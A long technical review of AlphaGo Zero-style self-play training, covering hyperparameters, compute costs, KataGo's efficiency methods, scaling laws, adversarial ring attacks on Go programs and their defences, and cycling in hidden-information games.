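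The number of new games per training step determines how often the network sees each position. If a game lasts 200 moves, ELF's ratio of 13 games per step adds 2,600 positions for every 2,048 used in training, so each position is used about 0.8 times on average. At AlphaGo Zero's ratio of 7, each is used about 1.5 times. Tian and colleagues found that a ratio well below 10 hurt their training, probably through severe overfitting, so they used only one training machine because a second would have halved the ratio. But AlphaGo Zero succeeded with 7 games per step, so 10 is not a universal minimum.

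AlphaGo Zero used the board's symmetries in its training data and in its search, where it randomly rotated or reflected each position before the network evaluated it. If the network misjudged a pattern in one orientation, evaluations in other orientations could partly cancel the error. AlphaZero did neither, and in Go it generated about four times as many games per training step.

### Step size and the two parts of the loss

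The learning rate sets how far the weights move at each training step. A high rate makes progress fast but unsteady, and lowering it allows finer adjustments. AlphaGo Zero and ELF both started at 0.01 and twice cut the rate by a factor of ten. Silver and colleagues report that AlphaZero started at 0.2 and cut the rate three times, although the comparison in the ELF paper gives its starting rate as 0.02.

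ELF trained for 500,000 steps at each learning rate, though judging by its win rates, half as many would probably have been enough. Tian and colleagues were surprised that the swings in strength did not shrink when the learning rate fell. The extension to two million steps used a learning rate of 0.00001, which made the weight changes very small. They suggest that training at such low rates may need a larger replay window to stay stable.

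AlphaGo Zero gave the policy loss and the value loss equal weight. Silver and colleagues considered this reasonable because game results are +1 or −1, which keeps the value errors moderate in size. For the comparison network that learned from human games, they gave the value loss a weight of only 0.01. All the positions in a game share one result, so a network that sees a fixed collection of games many times can memorise who won each of them. Self-play keeps replacing the games, which makes memorising the results harder.

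Tian and colleagues at Facebook accidentally multiplied the policy loss by 1/362, so their network learned values much faster than moves. It still reached about the level of a strong amateur, but then improved extremely slowly. They conclude that a search guided only by values has a fairly low maximum strength in Go.

Another problem came from batch normalisation, which rescales the signals inside a network using their average and spread. ELF's software kept running averages of both, but these lagged behind the changing weights and made the network play worse. The team solved this by recomputing the averages from 50 batches after every 1,000 training steps.

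### When to resign and when to change networks

AlphaGo Zero resigned clearly lost games to save computation. Resigning too early can record the wrong winner and removes comebacks from the training data. Silver and colleagues therefore disabled resignation in 10% of games, or about 2,500 of the 25,000 in each round of self-play, and measured how often a player that would have resigned still won. The program automatically adjusted its resignation threshold to keep this false-positive rate below 5%.

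ELF used the same 5% target, yet Black still resigned too early at the start of its run, so balanced sampling of Black and White wins was needed even with the check. Besides saving time, resignation shortens games. Once the network has learned the basics, this shifts its training towards the opening and the middle of the game, where Tian and colleagues think it can gain the most.

Gating protects the training data from a network that has become worse. After every 1,000 training steps, AlphaGo Zero's new network played 400 games against the best network so far, and it took over generating self-play games only if it won more than 55% of them. An equally strong network would pass this test by luck about 2% of the time. The gate also holds back small improvements. A network with a true win rate of 52.5% against the old one would pass only about 15% of the time.

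AlphaZero dropped the gate and always used the latest network. Tian and colleagues trained one small network with the gate and another without it, each for 12 hours, and the ungated network won 100 games to 0. On their hardware, the gated version had to stop and discard unfinished games whenever the network changed. Without these interruptions, the ungated version generated more than five times as many games. The 100–0 result therefore mostly reflects speed and does not show which procedure learns more from the same number of games.

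If training switches networks immediately, several networks may play different parts of the same game. Tian and colleagues tested this and found only a mild effect, which makes sense because the replay window already held games from many networks.

### Searching for better settings

DeepMind had tuned its programs systematically before AlphaGo Zero. In *Bayesian Optimization in AlphaGo*, Chen, Huang and colleagues (2018) tuned the original AlphaGo's search but not the training of its networks. They first tested each value of each setting separately, with 1,000 games per value. Even with 400 GPUs, testing five values for each of six settings this way would have taken 8.3 days and missed values that work well only in combination.

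Bayesian optimisation needs fewer games because it uses past results to choose the next test. A statistical model predicts the win rate f(θ) for every combination of settings θ, along with how uncertain each prediction is. The method then tests the combination with the highest expected improvement,

EI(θ) = E[max(f(θ) − f*, 0)]

where f* is usually the best result so far. A combination may be worth testing because its predicted win rate is high, or because the prediction is so uncertain that the true rate could be high. Each test took only 50 games. The random error of such a test is about seven percentage points, and the model took this into account.

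Tuning the search in two successive versions raised the win rate against the untuned program from 50% to 63.2% (94 Elo points) in the first and 64.4% (103 points) in the second. The paper's summary gives 66.5% for the tuning before the Lee Sedol match, but in the detailed results that figure comes from dividing thinking time better between moves, compared with a fixed 30 seconds per move. The best settings were often far from the ones the team had chosen by hand.

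Tuning had a larger effect on the fast games, played at about a quarter of a second per move, that supplied part of the training data for AlphaGo's networks. It made four versions of the fast player between 129 and 300 Elo points stronger. DeepMind chose AlphaGo Zero's search settings with the same kind of optimisation, using a network from a preliminary run, and optimised them again before the forty-day run using the network from the three-day run. AlphaGo Zero's search was therefore already tuned for Go before the runs that produced its smooth learning curves.

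Researchers with less computing power turned to smaller games. In *Analysis of Hyper-Parameters for Small Games*, Wang, Emmerich and colleagues (2020) varied 12 settings of an AlphaZero-like program for Othello on a 6 by 6 board. They tried a low, a middle and a high value of each setting while leaving the others unchanged. Each run took two to three days.

They report that too much training can lower performance. In their longest run, the loss fell as expected, rose again after about 120 rounds of self-play and training, and eventually returned to roughly its level at round 100. They suggest that the learning rate was too high, that the gate was badly set, or that the network overfitted. But they ran each setting only once, so chance may explain the rise. They also found that a lower loss does not always mean a stronger player, so the loss curve alone cannot show that strength fell.

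*Hyper-Parameter Sweep on AlphaZero General* (Wang, Emmerich and colleagues, 2019), an earlier version of the study, tests the move temperature by comparing three lengths for the random opening phase. The shortest, 10 moves, gave the best results. The researchers warn that making the phase too short would fill the training data with nearly identical games.

Wang and colleagues then varied four settings together: the number of rounds, games per round, simulations per move, and passes through the training data per round. Higher values of all four generally gave stronger players. On a limited budget, however, running many short rounds worked better than doing more work in each. This fits the training loop, in which a new round starts from a better network, while extra work within a round still relies on the old one.

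The same study tested the balance between the two losses on small versions of Othello, Connect Four and Gobang, with eight runs per choice. The best loss depended on the game and was usually not the plain sum that AlphaGo Zero used, though the researchers consider the sum a good default.

*Accelerating and Improving AlphaZero Using Population Based Training* (Wu, Wei and Wu, 2020) adjusted two settings during training, the learning rate and the weight of the value loss relative to the policy loss. It ran 16 agents in parallel, paired them at random for self-play, and trained each one on all the games. After each round, all 16 played a tournament. The three weakest agents copied the network weights and settings of the three strongest, then multiplied the copied settings by 0.8 or 1.2.

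The total number of self-play games stayed the same, so the extra compute was modest. ELF used 2,000 GPUs to play and 8 to train. Training 16 networks at that rate would take 128 GPUs and raise the total by about 6%.

On a 9 by 9 Go board, the agents' average learning rate rose from 0.02 to 0.03, then fell to about 0.003 by round 100, much like a schedule set by hand. The value weight, set to 1 in AlphaGo Zero, rose to 7.5 around round 70, fell to 2 by round 120, and then moved between 2 and 4. The best agent of each round usually beat all eight separately trained programs with fixed schedules. It also did better than two versions of the method that never varied the copied settings, so the benefit did not come only from having 16 agents.

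A single rating may not be enough to compare training settings, because around round 160 each of the eight fixed programs lost most of its games to at least one of the others.

On the full board, Wu and colleagues started from a network that had stopped improving, with a 47% win rate against ELF OpenGo. Another 100 rounds of ordinary training brought no gain. With population-based training, the win rate reached 71.2% after 30 rounds and 74% after 92, an improvement of about 200 Elo points. The earlier plateau was therefore not the limit for a network of that size. All these figures come from games against ELF, so the gain might be smaller against other opponents.

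### How much of the tuning was necessary?

Plaat attributes the stability of AlphaGo Zero to small training steps, a very large number of games and "quite some tuning". He adds that the reasons for the published values are not always clear, and that teams trying to reproduce the results spent much of their time on tuning. AlphaZero seems to contradict this, because it used the same settings for all three games except for the noise and, Plaat notes, a small difference in the learning-rate schedule for Go.

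The two accounts are compatible, because AlphaZero inherited most of its settings from a program that DeepMind had already tuned. Its success shows that good values for Go also work in two very different games, chess and shogi, but not that an untuned program would have succeeded. DeepMind also tried a simpler way of representing moves in chess and shogi and got almost the same final strength with slightly slower training, so the results were not sensitive to every design choice.

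Of Plaat's three explanations, the large number of games has the best support. AlphaZero generated about 30 games per training step in Go, 34 in shogi and 63 in chess, far above the level at which ELF had trouble. This may have made it less sensitive to other settings, though nobody tested that directly. Training times still differed between games under the same settings. DeepMind's *AlphaZero shedding new light on chess shogi and Go* gives about 9 hours for chess, 12 hours for shogi and 13 days for Go in the final version.

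The evidence for low learning rates is weaker. AlphaZero's initial learning rate was 20 times AlphaGo Zero's, and its doubled batch size accounts for only part of that difference. In ELF, lower rates did not make the network's strength steadier. But the population-based method reduced the learning rate on its own, so lower rates seem to help late in training.

Volunteers also reproduced the method without a company's data centre. *Mobile Networks for Computer Go* (2020) describes Leela Zero, an open-source program whose contributors donated GPU time, and reports success in both Go and chess, where the project became known as Leela Chess Zero. Leela Zero reached superhuman strength in Go, so the training loop can work on a changing collection of home computers. But it is not a clean test of how stable self-play is on its own, because Leela Zero at times also trained on data from the stronger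 ELF networks. *Accelerating Self-Play Learning in Go* (2019), the paper on a later program called KataGo, notes that this probably sped up its learning.

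## How much computing does the loop need, and what made it cheaper?

Nearly all the cost of an AlphaGo Zero-style run comes from playing the games. The three-day run produced 4.9 million games. If a game lasts about 200 moves, each move takes 1,600 simulations, and each simulation evaluates one position, the run needed

4.9 million × 200 × 1,600 ≈ 1.6 trillion network evaluations.

Training used about 1.4 billion positions, in 700,000 batches of 2,048. Training on a position takes roughly three times as much computing as evaluating it, because the algorithm also has to work out how to change every weight. Training was therefore equivalent to about 4.3 billion evaluations, or 0.3% of the total. Wu and colleagues point out that AlphaZero also used far more chips for self-play (5,000) than for training (64). For the loop to need much less computing, a program has to play fewer games, search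 less per move or use a smaller network.

AlphaZero's main Go run took about 41 chip-years, and ELF OpenGo took about 74 GPU-years. *Search-contempt* (2025), which proposes a way to do chess self-play with less computing, estimates that AlphaZero's chess training probably cost tens of millions of dollars. That looks too high for the run itself. The run used 5,000 chips for nine hours, or 45,000 chip-hours, so even $10 million would mean more than $200 per chip-hour.

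### KataGo

According to *Accelerating Self-Play Learning in Go*, David Wu's open-source Go program KataGo overtook ELF after training for 19 days on about 27 GPUs of the type ELF had used. That is 1.4 GPU-years, about one-fiftieth of the computing ELF needed. With 1,600 simulations per move on each side, KataGo won 239 of 400 games against ELF. It also won two matches at equal thinking time.

KataGo played 4.2 million games, about a fifth of ELF's number, and averaged at most 400 simulations per move compared with ELF's 1,600. Together these differences cut the number of evaluations roughly 20-fold. Many of the evaluations also took less computation, because KataGo started with a small network and moved to larger ones as training progressed. By Wu's formula, the first network needed about 1/24 as much computation per position as the last, which took over after seven and a half days. Several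 changes to the training helped KataGo learn more from each game.

One of them varies the number of simulations between moves. The value gets only one result per game, so it learns best from many quick games. The policy gets a target at every move, but learns little from it unless the search is long enough to depart from the network's initial move probabilities. For most of the run, KataGo therefore used up to 1,000 simulations on a random quarter of the moves and up to 200 on the others. It turned off the exploration noise in the short searches and trained only on positions that had a long search. A 200-move game then takes at most 50 × 1,000 + 150 × 200 = 80,000 simulations, compared with 200,000 if every search is long. With the simulations needed for one fully searched game, KataGo gets 2.5 results and 125 policy targets instead of one result and 200 targets.

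KataGo also forces the search to give unlikely moves a fair trial. AlphaGo Zero's noise may get such a move its first visit, but one poor estimate can keep the search from returning to it. In KataGo, every move at the root that has received a visit gets at least

n(a) = √(2 · P(a) · N)

visits, where P(a) is its prior with noise included and N is the total number of visits so far. A move with a prior of 0.02 gets at least 4 of the first 400 visits and about 6 of the first 1,000. Most of these moves are bad, and training on the plain visit counts would teach the network to play them. KataGo therefore subtracts up to n(a) visits from each move except the most-visited one before it stores the target. It stops subtracting if the move's search score would otherwise reach that of the most-visited move, so a good discovery keeps its visits. It then drops any move with only one visit left.

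KataGo's global pooling changes the network itself. The network's convolutional layers compute each point's features from a small patch around it, so information takes many layers to cross the board. But in a Go fight called a ko, a player has to make a threat elsewhere before recapturing a stone, so a distant corner can decide the fight. At a few places in the network, global pooling computes the average and maximum of some features over the whole board and uses them to adjust the features at every point.

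Finally, KataGo's network learns to predict who will own each point at the end, the final score, and the opponent's next move, as well as the move and the winner. If the network misjudges one corner and the player loses because of it, the result alone doesn't show which part of the board caused the loss. But the ownership target produces a large error in that corner, so training can correct the mistake from fewer games.

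Wu measured each method's effect by leaving it out of a training run of about two days. A run with all the methods reached 1,329 Elo with the same amount of self-play computation.

| Method left out | Elo without it | Speed-up from the method |
|---|---|---|
| Varying the number of simulations | 1,242 | 1.37 times |
| Forced visits and corrected targets | 1,276 | 1.25 times |
| Global pooling | 1,153 | 1.60 times |
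| Predicting the opponent's reply | 1,255 | 1.30 times |
| Predicting ownership and score | 1,139 | 1.65 times |
| Go-specific inputs and shortcuts | 1,168 | 1.55 times |

The speed-ups multiply to about 9, well short of 50. Wu suspects that 9 is too low, because several methods were still becoming more useful when the short runs ended. He attributes some of the remaining difference to software and hardware. All the test runs also used growing networks, so they do not measure how much computing this saved. The first four methods in the table do not depend on the rules of Go, and their speed-ups multiply to about 3.6.

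KataGo is still training in a public run, to which volunteers have donated GPU time since November 2020. By mid-November 2026, KataGo listed 1,520 contributors and 106 million training games, about 25 times as many games as in the 19-day run. *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2022), a paper on attacks against KataGo, put the training behind the latest KataGo networks at the time at over 15,000 GPU-days, about 30 times the figure for the 19-day run.

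In August 2026 KataGo began switching its self-play to transformers, networks that let every point on the board draw directly on information from every other point. The latest transformer is the project's highest-rated network, although the developers think training problems are still limiting the new design's performance. These ratings come only from games between KataGo networks, so they may be somewhat inflated.

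### Gumbel AlphaZero

KataGo's long searches still use hundreds of simulations. With only a few, AlphaZero's search can make the policy worse, as in the earlier three-move example from Danihelka and colleagues (priors of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, values of 0, 0 and 1). Gumbel AlphaZero avoids this by using chance to decide which moves to search:

1. It adds a random number g(a) to the logarithm of each move's prior. The numbers come from the Gumbel distribution, a bell-shaped curve with a longer tail on the right.
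2. It searches the n moves with the highest sums.
3. Among these, it plays the move with the highest g(a) + log P(a) + σ(q(a)), where q(a) is the value that the search found and σ is an increasing function.

Adding Gumbel noise to the log of each move's prior makes the move's probability of having the highest sum equal to its prior. Taking the n moves with the highest sums is therefore the same as drawing n moves from the policy without replacement, so no simulation goes to a repeated draw.

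This cannot make the policy worse. Without σ(q(a)) in the third step, the program would play the move with the highest sum, which is an ordinary draw from the policy, so its average value would equal the policy's own. Adding σ(q(a)) can change the choice only to a move with a higher value, so the program does at least as well for every set of random numbers, and therefore on average.

In the example with two simulations, the good move is among the two searched with probability

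0.2 + 0.5 × (0.2 / 0.5) + 0.3 × (0.2 / 0.7) ≈ 0.49.

If σ gives enough weight to the values, the program plays the good move whenever it finds that move, so its average value rises from 0.2 to 0.49. Two draws with replacement would find the move only 36% of the time. The guarantee assumes the search's values are correct.

The training target also changes, because targets based on visit shares would still be zero for every unsearched move. Gumbel AlphaZero raises the probability of moves that did better than the policy's estimated average and lowers the probability of those that did worse. It treats an unsearched move as average. With larger budgets, the search drops the weaker half of the moves after each round, so 200 simulations and 16 moves give four rounds of about 50 simulations each.

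Danihelka and colleagues tested the idea on 9 by 9 Go with MuZero, a version of AlphaZero that searches with a learned model of the game instead of its rules. The original MuZero failed to learn with 16 or fewer simulations per move, while the Gumbel version learned reliably with two. With 400 simulations on the full board, the Gumbel version was at least as good as the original but had no comparable advantage, so the method helps most when computing is scarce.

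### Self-play on one machine

Self-play that needs less computing now also works in chess. In *Engineering Efficient Self-Play Chess*, Braun (2026) trained a program from random weights in two and a half days on one machine with eight GPUs. The program played 3.25 million games, and its search grew from 300 to 800 visits per move as it improved. With 100,000 simulations per move, the final program scored 53% against Stockfish 13 limited to 200,000 positions per move. Braun estimates its rating at 3,251 with search and about 1,660 without it, on a scale based on limited versions of Stockfish.

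Braun's run used about 120 simulations for every position in a training batch, compared with about 1,100 in the AlphaGo Zero calculation. The number was lower partly because Braun trained on each new position about four times. Training and self-play shared GPUs, so using fewer simulations shortened the run only when training was waiting for new games.

About half of Braun's games started from stored positions that still had promising alternatives to explore. *Regret-Guided Search Control for Efficient Learning in AlphaZero* (2026) describes an earlier method of this kind, Go-Exploit, which starts some games from randomly chosen stored positions. Go-Exploit learned more than AlphaZero from the same amount of data in Connect Four and 9 by 9 Go.

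### How strength grows with computing

Researchers can use small games to measure how much extra computing improves play. For *Scaling Scaling Laws with Board Games*, Andy Jones trained about 200 AlphaZero-style networks on Hex boards from 3 by 3 to 9 by 9, using about 500 GPU-hours in total. Between random and perfect play, each tenfold increase in training computation added about 500 Elo. Each doubling added about 150 Elo, enough to win roughly two games in three. Perfect play took about seven times as much computation each time the board grew by one size, and results from the smaller boards predicted those on the larger ones well.

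Jones also measured how far training can replace search during a game. On the 9 by 9 board, a network trained with ten times as much computation needed about 15 times less search to play at the same strength, for example about 10 simulations per move instead of 150. Search cannot be reduced below one simulation per move. Extra training suits a program that will play many games, because training is done once, while search is repeated for every move.

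Neumann and Gros (2022), in *Scaling Laws for a Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning Model*, found the same pattern in Connect Four and in Pentago, a five-in-a-row game in which players rotate parts of the board. They write playing strength as γ, with Elo = 400 · log₁₀ γ, so that the expected score against an opponent is γ₁ / (γ₁ + γ₂). Strength then follows a power law in the training computation C:

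γ ∝ C^0.55

Ten times as much computation multiplies γ by about 3.5 and adds 220 Elo, less than half the gain in Hex. Neumann and Gros could not explain the difference, though their networks grew only in width, while Jones's also grew in depth. *Two AI Metrics Diverged* (2026) points out that the same results look like steady growth in Elo but multiplicative growth in γ, so how fast progress appears depends on the measure.

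The best network size also grew with the training computation C, roughly as C^0.62. With ten times the computation, the best network is about four times as large and trains on about 2.4 times as much data. Training should stop well before the network's strength levels off, because by then a larger network would make better use of the computation. By this rule, the networks of AlphaGo Zero and AlphaZero could have been up to 100 times too small for the computation used to train them. That estimate is a long extrapolation from simple networks on small boards, and a larger network would also have allowed fewer simulations in the same thinking time.

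### When a larger network plays worse

Larger networks do not always help. In *AlphaZero Neural Scaling and Zipf's Law* (2024), Neumann and Gros trained AlphaZero on checkers and Oware, a board game in which players capture seeds. Strength rose with network size, then fell. The networks had not reached perfect play, since Oware networks trained with other settings achieved higher ratings.

Neumann and Gros trace the decline to the positions that come up most often. In Connect Four and Pentago, these are openings, because the games soon branch out in many directions. In checkers and Oware, players keep removing pieces, so many games also end in the same few nearly empty positions. The larger Oware networks predicted results better from these endings but worse from the openings. The endings matter little because a search can usually solve them even without a good network, while a mistake in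 the opening can lose the game.

The largest Oware network first improved on openings, then got worse at them. One possible reason is that the expected result of an opening keeps changing as the players improve, while the result of a late position is nearly fixed, so the network may forget openings while retaining what it learned about endings. Simply removing late positions from the training data did not solve the problem, so this explanation is incomplete. Neumann and Gros note that Go and chess, unlike Oware, do not narrow to a small set of endings.

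In *An Empirical Study of Reinforcement Learning Scaling Laws*, Zheng, Lyle and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2026) found a related irregularity outside self-play. They trained single agents on two video games and gave them Elo ratings by comparing their scores on the same levels. The ratings rose steadily enough to predict the results of runs with up to 100 times as much computation. But in one of the games, Craftax, the best network size tended to rise with the computing budget, but not steadily. They conclude that not every environment will have a reliable scaling law.

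## What do self-play agents fail to learn about Go?

KataGo's ratings measure its strength only in the positions that its own networks reach. Self-play corrects only the mistakes that the opponent exploits, and the opponent is a copy that makes the same mistakes. Suppose the network wrongly rates a formation of stones as safe. The player who owns the stones does not defend them, and the other player does not attack them, because both use the same wrong value. The formation survives, and the network trains on another example in which it was safe.

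Go programmers already knew of some gaps like this. *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, which draws on discussions with KataGo's developer David Wu, lists ladders, captures of very large groups, and an opening called Mi Yuting's Flying Dagger, which requires a few unusual moves. Wu repaired these by hand, which only works for weaknesses that somebody has noticed. For example, he gave the network the results of a separate ladder-reading routine and added many variations of the opening to the training games.

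### Training an opponent against a frozen KataGo

To look for unknown weaknesses, Tony Wang, Adam Gleave and the other researchers behind *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* trained a second program, the attacker, to beat KataGo. Its training resembled KataGo's own, with three changes:

- The opponent was a fixed KataGo network that did not learn from the games.
- The attacker trained only on its own moves, since it had no reason to imitate KataGo.
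- When the attacker's search reached a position with KataGo to move, it took the move from KataGo's network instead of its own. An ordinary search rejects a trap that a good opponent would avoid, but this one values any trap that KataGo would walk into.

The attacker could evaluate any position with KataGo's network but had no access to its weights. The attacker started from random weights and would have lost every game against full-strength KataGo, so it first played an early KataGo network without search. Each time its win rate passed a threshold, it faced a later network or more search, up to 131,072 simulations per move. Training took about a million games, compared with 57 million for KataGo, and about 14% of KataGo's compute.

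The first attacker won by a trick with the scoring. A game of Go ends when both players pass. Human players then agree on which stones are dead and remove them, but the computer rules used here leave them on the board, where they can cancel the territory around them. The attacker left such stones in KataGo's territory, and KataGo passed too early. The researchers blocked the trick by restricting when KataGo could pass, then trained a new attacker, which found a far more serious weakness. These are its results against KataGo without the passing restriction:

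| KataGo's simulations per move | Games | Attacker's win rate |
|---|---|---|
| No search | 1,000 | 100% |
| 4,096 | 1,000 | 97.3% |
| 1 million | 50 | 82% |
| 10 million | 50 | 72% |

The researchers estimate that KataGo plays better than any human once it runs more than 128 simulations per move. At ten million simulations, each move takes over an hour on a fast home computer.

In more than 2,300 public games on the KGS server, the attacker ranked at about the level of a novice, and a novice on the research team beat it. Yet the attacker beats KataGo, and KataGo beats the novice, so no set of Elo ratings can represent all three results.

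### The ring

Connected stones of one colour form a group, and the empty points next to the group are its liberties. A player captures a group by filling its last liberty. The attacker wins in three stages:

1. It places a small group that looks dead, and KataGo surrounds it. KataGo's surrounding stones join up into a ring.
2. The attacker gradually surrounds the ring from outside. In one game that the researchers analysed, this took more than 100 moves.
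3. It fills the ring's last liberties and captures all of it, which decides the game.

KataGo could save the ring by capturing the small group inside it, which even a human with a few months' experience might see, but it plays elsewhere. Its estimated chance of winning typically stays above 99% for most of the game and often collapses only one move before the ring is captured.

Kellin Pelrine, the team's Go expert, learned the method from the attacker's game records and used it without computer help. Pelrine won 14 of 15 games against a KataGo bot that was then the strongest available on KGS, and also beat KataGo and Leela Zero when each ran 100,000 simulations per move. Pelrine even won after giving the KGS bot a handicap of nine stones, placed on the board before the game began. A professional with that advantage would almost never lose to anyone.

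Other Go programs share this weakness. Players have since used the ring against ELF OpenGo and several other programs. The trained attacker also won 8 of 132 games against Leela Zero and 5 of 142 against ELF, although it had trained only against KataGo and still predicted KataGo's moves when playing them.

### What the network misjudges

Wu suspects that the network counts the ring's liberties more than once. Information about liberties passes from stone to stone through the network's layers. In a ring, this information can travel all the way round, and the network may not detect that it has returned to its starting point. The network would then treat a group with few liberties as if it had many.

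The researchers tested whether the ring shape mattered by changing single stones to open the ring. These changes left the best moves and the liberties the same and moved the score by at most a point, but many KataGo networks evaluated the boards with open and closed rings very differently. The activations of a few groups of units in the network's 26th layer also depended strongly on whether the ring was closed. The ring shape itself therefore matters, though these tests do not confirm that double counting is the reason. Rings are rare in normal play, so self-play had given the network few chances to correct the error.

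More search helps only when it reaches the capture. The network scores any line of play that stops earlier, and it still rates the ring as safe. The researchers took ten positions in which KataGo had made the losing mistake with 1,600 simulations. With 500,000 simulations, it found a winning move in eight of them.

But the attacker also adapted to deeper search. After it trained against KataGo with more simulations, KataGo's last chance to escape came on average 8.4 moves before the capture, up from 6.4 for an earlier version of the attacker. The researchers also tested five positions from games that KataGo had lost with a million simulations per move. KataGo still chose a losing move in all five with a billion simulations.

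### Three attempts at a repair

KataGo's developers responded in December 2022 by starting about 0.08% of self-play games from ring positions. Wu spent hours adding similar positions with different numbers of liberties, so that the network would learn to tell safe rings from endangered ones. By May 2023, the original attacker won only 6% of its games against KataGo without search. But after further training, the attacker won 47% of its games against the same network with 4,096 simulations per move.

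Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, tested this defence and two others against newly trained attackers.

**Training on chosen positions.** KataGo continued this approach and raised the share of such games to a few tenths of a percent. One new attacker beat the December 2023 network with another ring. A second exploited a different weakness with the "gift attack" and won 91% of games against KataGo at 512 simulations per move. The attack induces KataGo to give up two stones. Normally KataGo could capture one stone back, but the rule against repeating a position forbids the recapture. KataGo makes this mistake even though its network has an input that marks moves forbidden by this rule.

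In February 2024 Wu added positions from both attacks to the training. By May the ring attacker's win rate had fallen from 65% to 3%, and the gift attacker won none of 200 games. Tseng and colleagues then trained another attacker, which beat the May network with a larger ring.

Starting from the 2022 network, the researchers alternated between training KataGo against the attacker and training the attacker against the improved KataGo, for nine rounds. In its training rounds, KataGo played 18% of its games against the attacker and the rest against itself. The final network beat all the attackers it had trained against, but lost most of its games to the next attacker at 4,096 simulations per move.

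If KataGo's convolutional layers caused the error by working on small patches of the board, a transformer might avoid it. Tseng and colleagues trained a transformer from scratch through self-play and estimate that it reached the level of top human professionals, but it also lost to the ring attack.

| Defended network | Attacker's win rate at 4,096 simulations | At 65,536 simulations | Attacker's computing relative to the network's |
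|---|---|---|---|
| KataGo, December 2023 | 65% | 27% | 13% |
| KataGo, May 2024 | 75% | 56% | 9% |
| After nine rounds | 59% | 42% | 26% |
| Transformer | Not given | 78% | 467% |

The last column includes the training of the earlier attackers that each new one started from. The transformer's figure is high partly because the transformer had relatively little training. Training it took 563 GPU-days, and adapting an existing attacker to it took 409.

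These results show that repairing a known weakness takes relatively little compute, but making the repair cover similar weaknesses is hard. Human players see the rings as the same trap, so a player who can escape one can escape the others. KataGo's networks seem to learn each variation separately. Over the nine rounds, training the defence took 282 GPU-days, while training attackers to find different attacks took 5,114, about 18 times as much. Nobody knows how many different attacks the defence would need to train on.

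The repeated rounds of training did give some protection. Tseng and colleagues trained another attacker from an early version that had never used the ring. This attacker won 81% of games against the final network at 512 simulations per move, but only 4% at 4,096. The training also made the network weaker in ordinary play, and it lost 66% of its games to the 2022 network it had started from.

Wu had suggested that the weakness arises because convolutional networks learn a local rule for judging groups that fails on large ones, but the transformer has the same weakness and no convolutional layers. Tseng and colleagues consider self-play a likely cause, because playing an identical opponent does little to encourage exploration. They did not test a strong program trained without self-play, so the cause could also be something common to deep networks. A much deeper transformer might do better,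 but their result gives no reason to expect KataGo's switch to transformers in 2026 to remove the weakness on its own.

### Is a frozen opponent a fair test?

One objection is that the attacker had an unfair advantage because it could play a million games against an opponent that never learned from its losses and could consult that opponent's network during its search. A human champion who lost to the ring once would probably avoid it in the next game. No program plays Go perfectly, so enough practice against a fixed opponent is bound to reveal some weakness.

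The definition of exploitability assumes a fixed opponent. If a win scores +1 and a loss −1, the attacker's 97.3% win rate against KataGo at 4,096 simulations gives it an average of 0.973 − 0.027 ≈ 0.95 per game. Equilibrium play averages zero if the players alternate colours, so KataGo's exploitability at this setting is at least about 0.95. A player who always chooses Rock in rock-paper-scissors has an exploitability of 1. A released program is also usually fixed until its next update, so a player who finds a winning method can keep using it. Pelrine beat the KGS bot without access to its network.

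The objection still matters for how often such losses would happen in practice. KataGo had been public since 2019, and the researchers knew of no one who had exploited the ring before their attacker found it. Tseng and colleagues also suggest that a program might become harder to exploit if it kept learning during a series of games.

They also propose a test that does not depend on how much practice the attacker had. A program fails if an ordinary human, taking over at a few well-chosen moments without hindsight, could consistently save games the program would lose. All the defended networks fail this test because a human would capture the stones inside the ring.

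### Shin Jin-seo's match with KataGo

Apart from such weaknesses, KataGo remains stronger than any human. In July 2026 the world's top-ranked player, Shin Jin-seo of South Korea, beat it 2–1 in Seoul after losing the first game, but he received a two-stone handicap in every game. PC Gamer reported the result in *Go grandmaster becomes first human to win series against advanced AI engine*, a headline that doesn't mention the handicap.

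The handicap was worth about 17 points, according to 羊城晚报's *韩国棋手申真谞九段，力克人工智能KataGo！* (2026), a Chinese newspaper report on the second game. Shin had five hours per game, then a 30-second countdown for each move. KataGo had 20 seconds per move and could not calculate during Shin's turns. 观察者网's *受让两子，世界排名第一韩国棋手赢了AI* (2026) put Shin's chances of winning the deciding game at 99% when it began. But most observers had expected him to lose the match, because KataGo had an overwhelming record against professionals who received the same handicap.

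Shin won the second game by 4.5 points and the third by 11.5, so KataGo recovered roughly 12 points of the handicap in the second game and 5 in the third. These figures may overstate the difference in skill, because a player who is ahead can give up points to keep the game simple. Shin tried to avoid fights and protect his lead. In the second game he chose the Flying Dagger opening because its long sequence of moves fills much of the board early, leaving KataGo less room to catch up.

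The match shows that the best human player can win with a two-stone head start, but not that humans have caught up. In the games with the ring, Pelrine gave an earlier KataGo bot a nine-stone head start and still won.

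## Why does the same loop break down when information is hidden?

More training games could in principle correct KataGo's mistakes with the ring, because exact policy iteration leads to perfect play in Go. With hidden information, the loop can fail even when every calculation is exact. *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Self-Play in Imperfect-Information Games* (Heinrich and Silver, 2016) tested a procedure that repeatedly replaces each player's strategy with the best response to the other's latest one. This procedure reaches an equilibrium in any finite two-player zero-sum game where everything is visible, but it did not in their test with hidden information. When information is hidden, training can cycle through the same strategies, good play often has to be random, and a position has no fixed value for a network to learn.

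### Training that goes in circles

Suppose an agent starts by always playing Rock in rock-paper-scissors, and each round of training replaces it with the best response to its latest version. It switches to Paper, then Scissors, then back to Rock, and repeats this cycle forever. Every version beats the one before it, so a rating like ELF's self-play Elo would keep rising, while the agent's exploitability stays at 1. The average of its strategies over the first 100 rounds plays Rock 34% of the time and the other two moves 33% each, and has an exploitability of only 0.01.

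Changing the strategy in smaller steps does not stop the cycling. A simple gradient-type rule called multiplicative weights updates the probability x of each move a as

x(a) ← x(a) · e^(η · v(a)) / Z

where v(a) is the move's average payoff against the current strategy, η is the step size, and Z rescales the probabilities so that they add up to 1. Starting near the equilibrium with η = 1, the agent favours Rock, then Paper, then Scissors, then Rock again:

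| Updates | Rock | Paper | Scissors | Exploitability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.40 | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0.10 |
| 4 | 0.28 | 0.45 | 0.27 | 0.18 |
| 8 | 0.22 | 0.24 | 0.54 | 0.30 |
| 12 | 0.65 | 0.14 | 0.21 | 0.44 |

The average of all 13 strategies along the way has an exploitability of about 0.06, lower than any single one of them.

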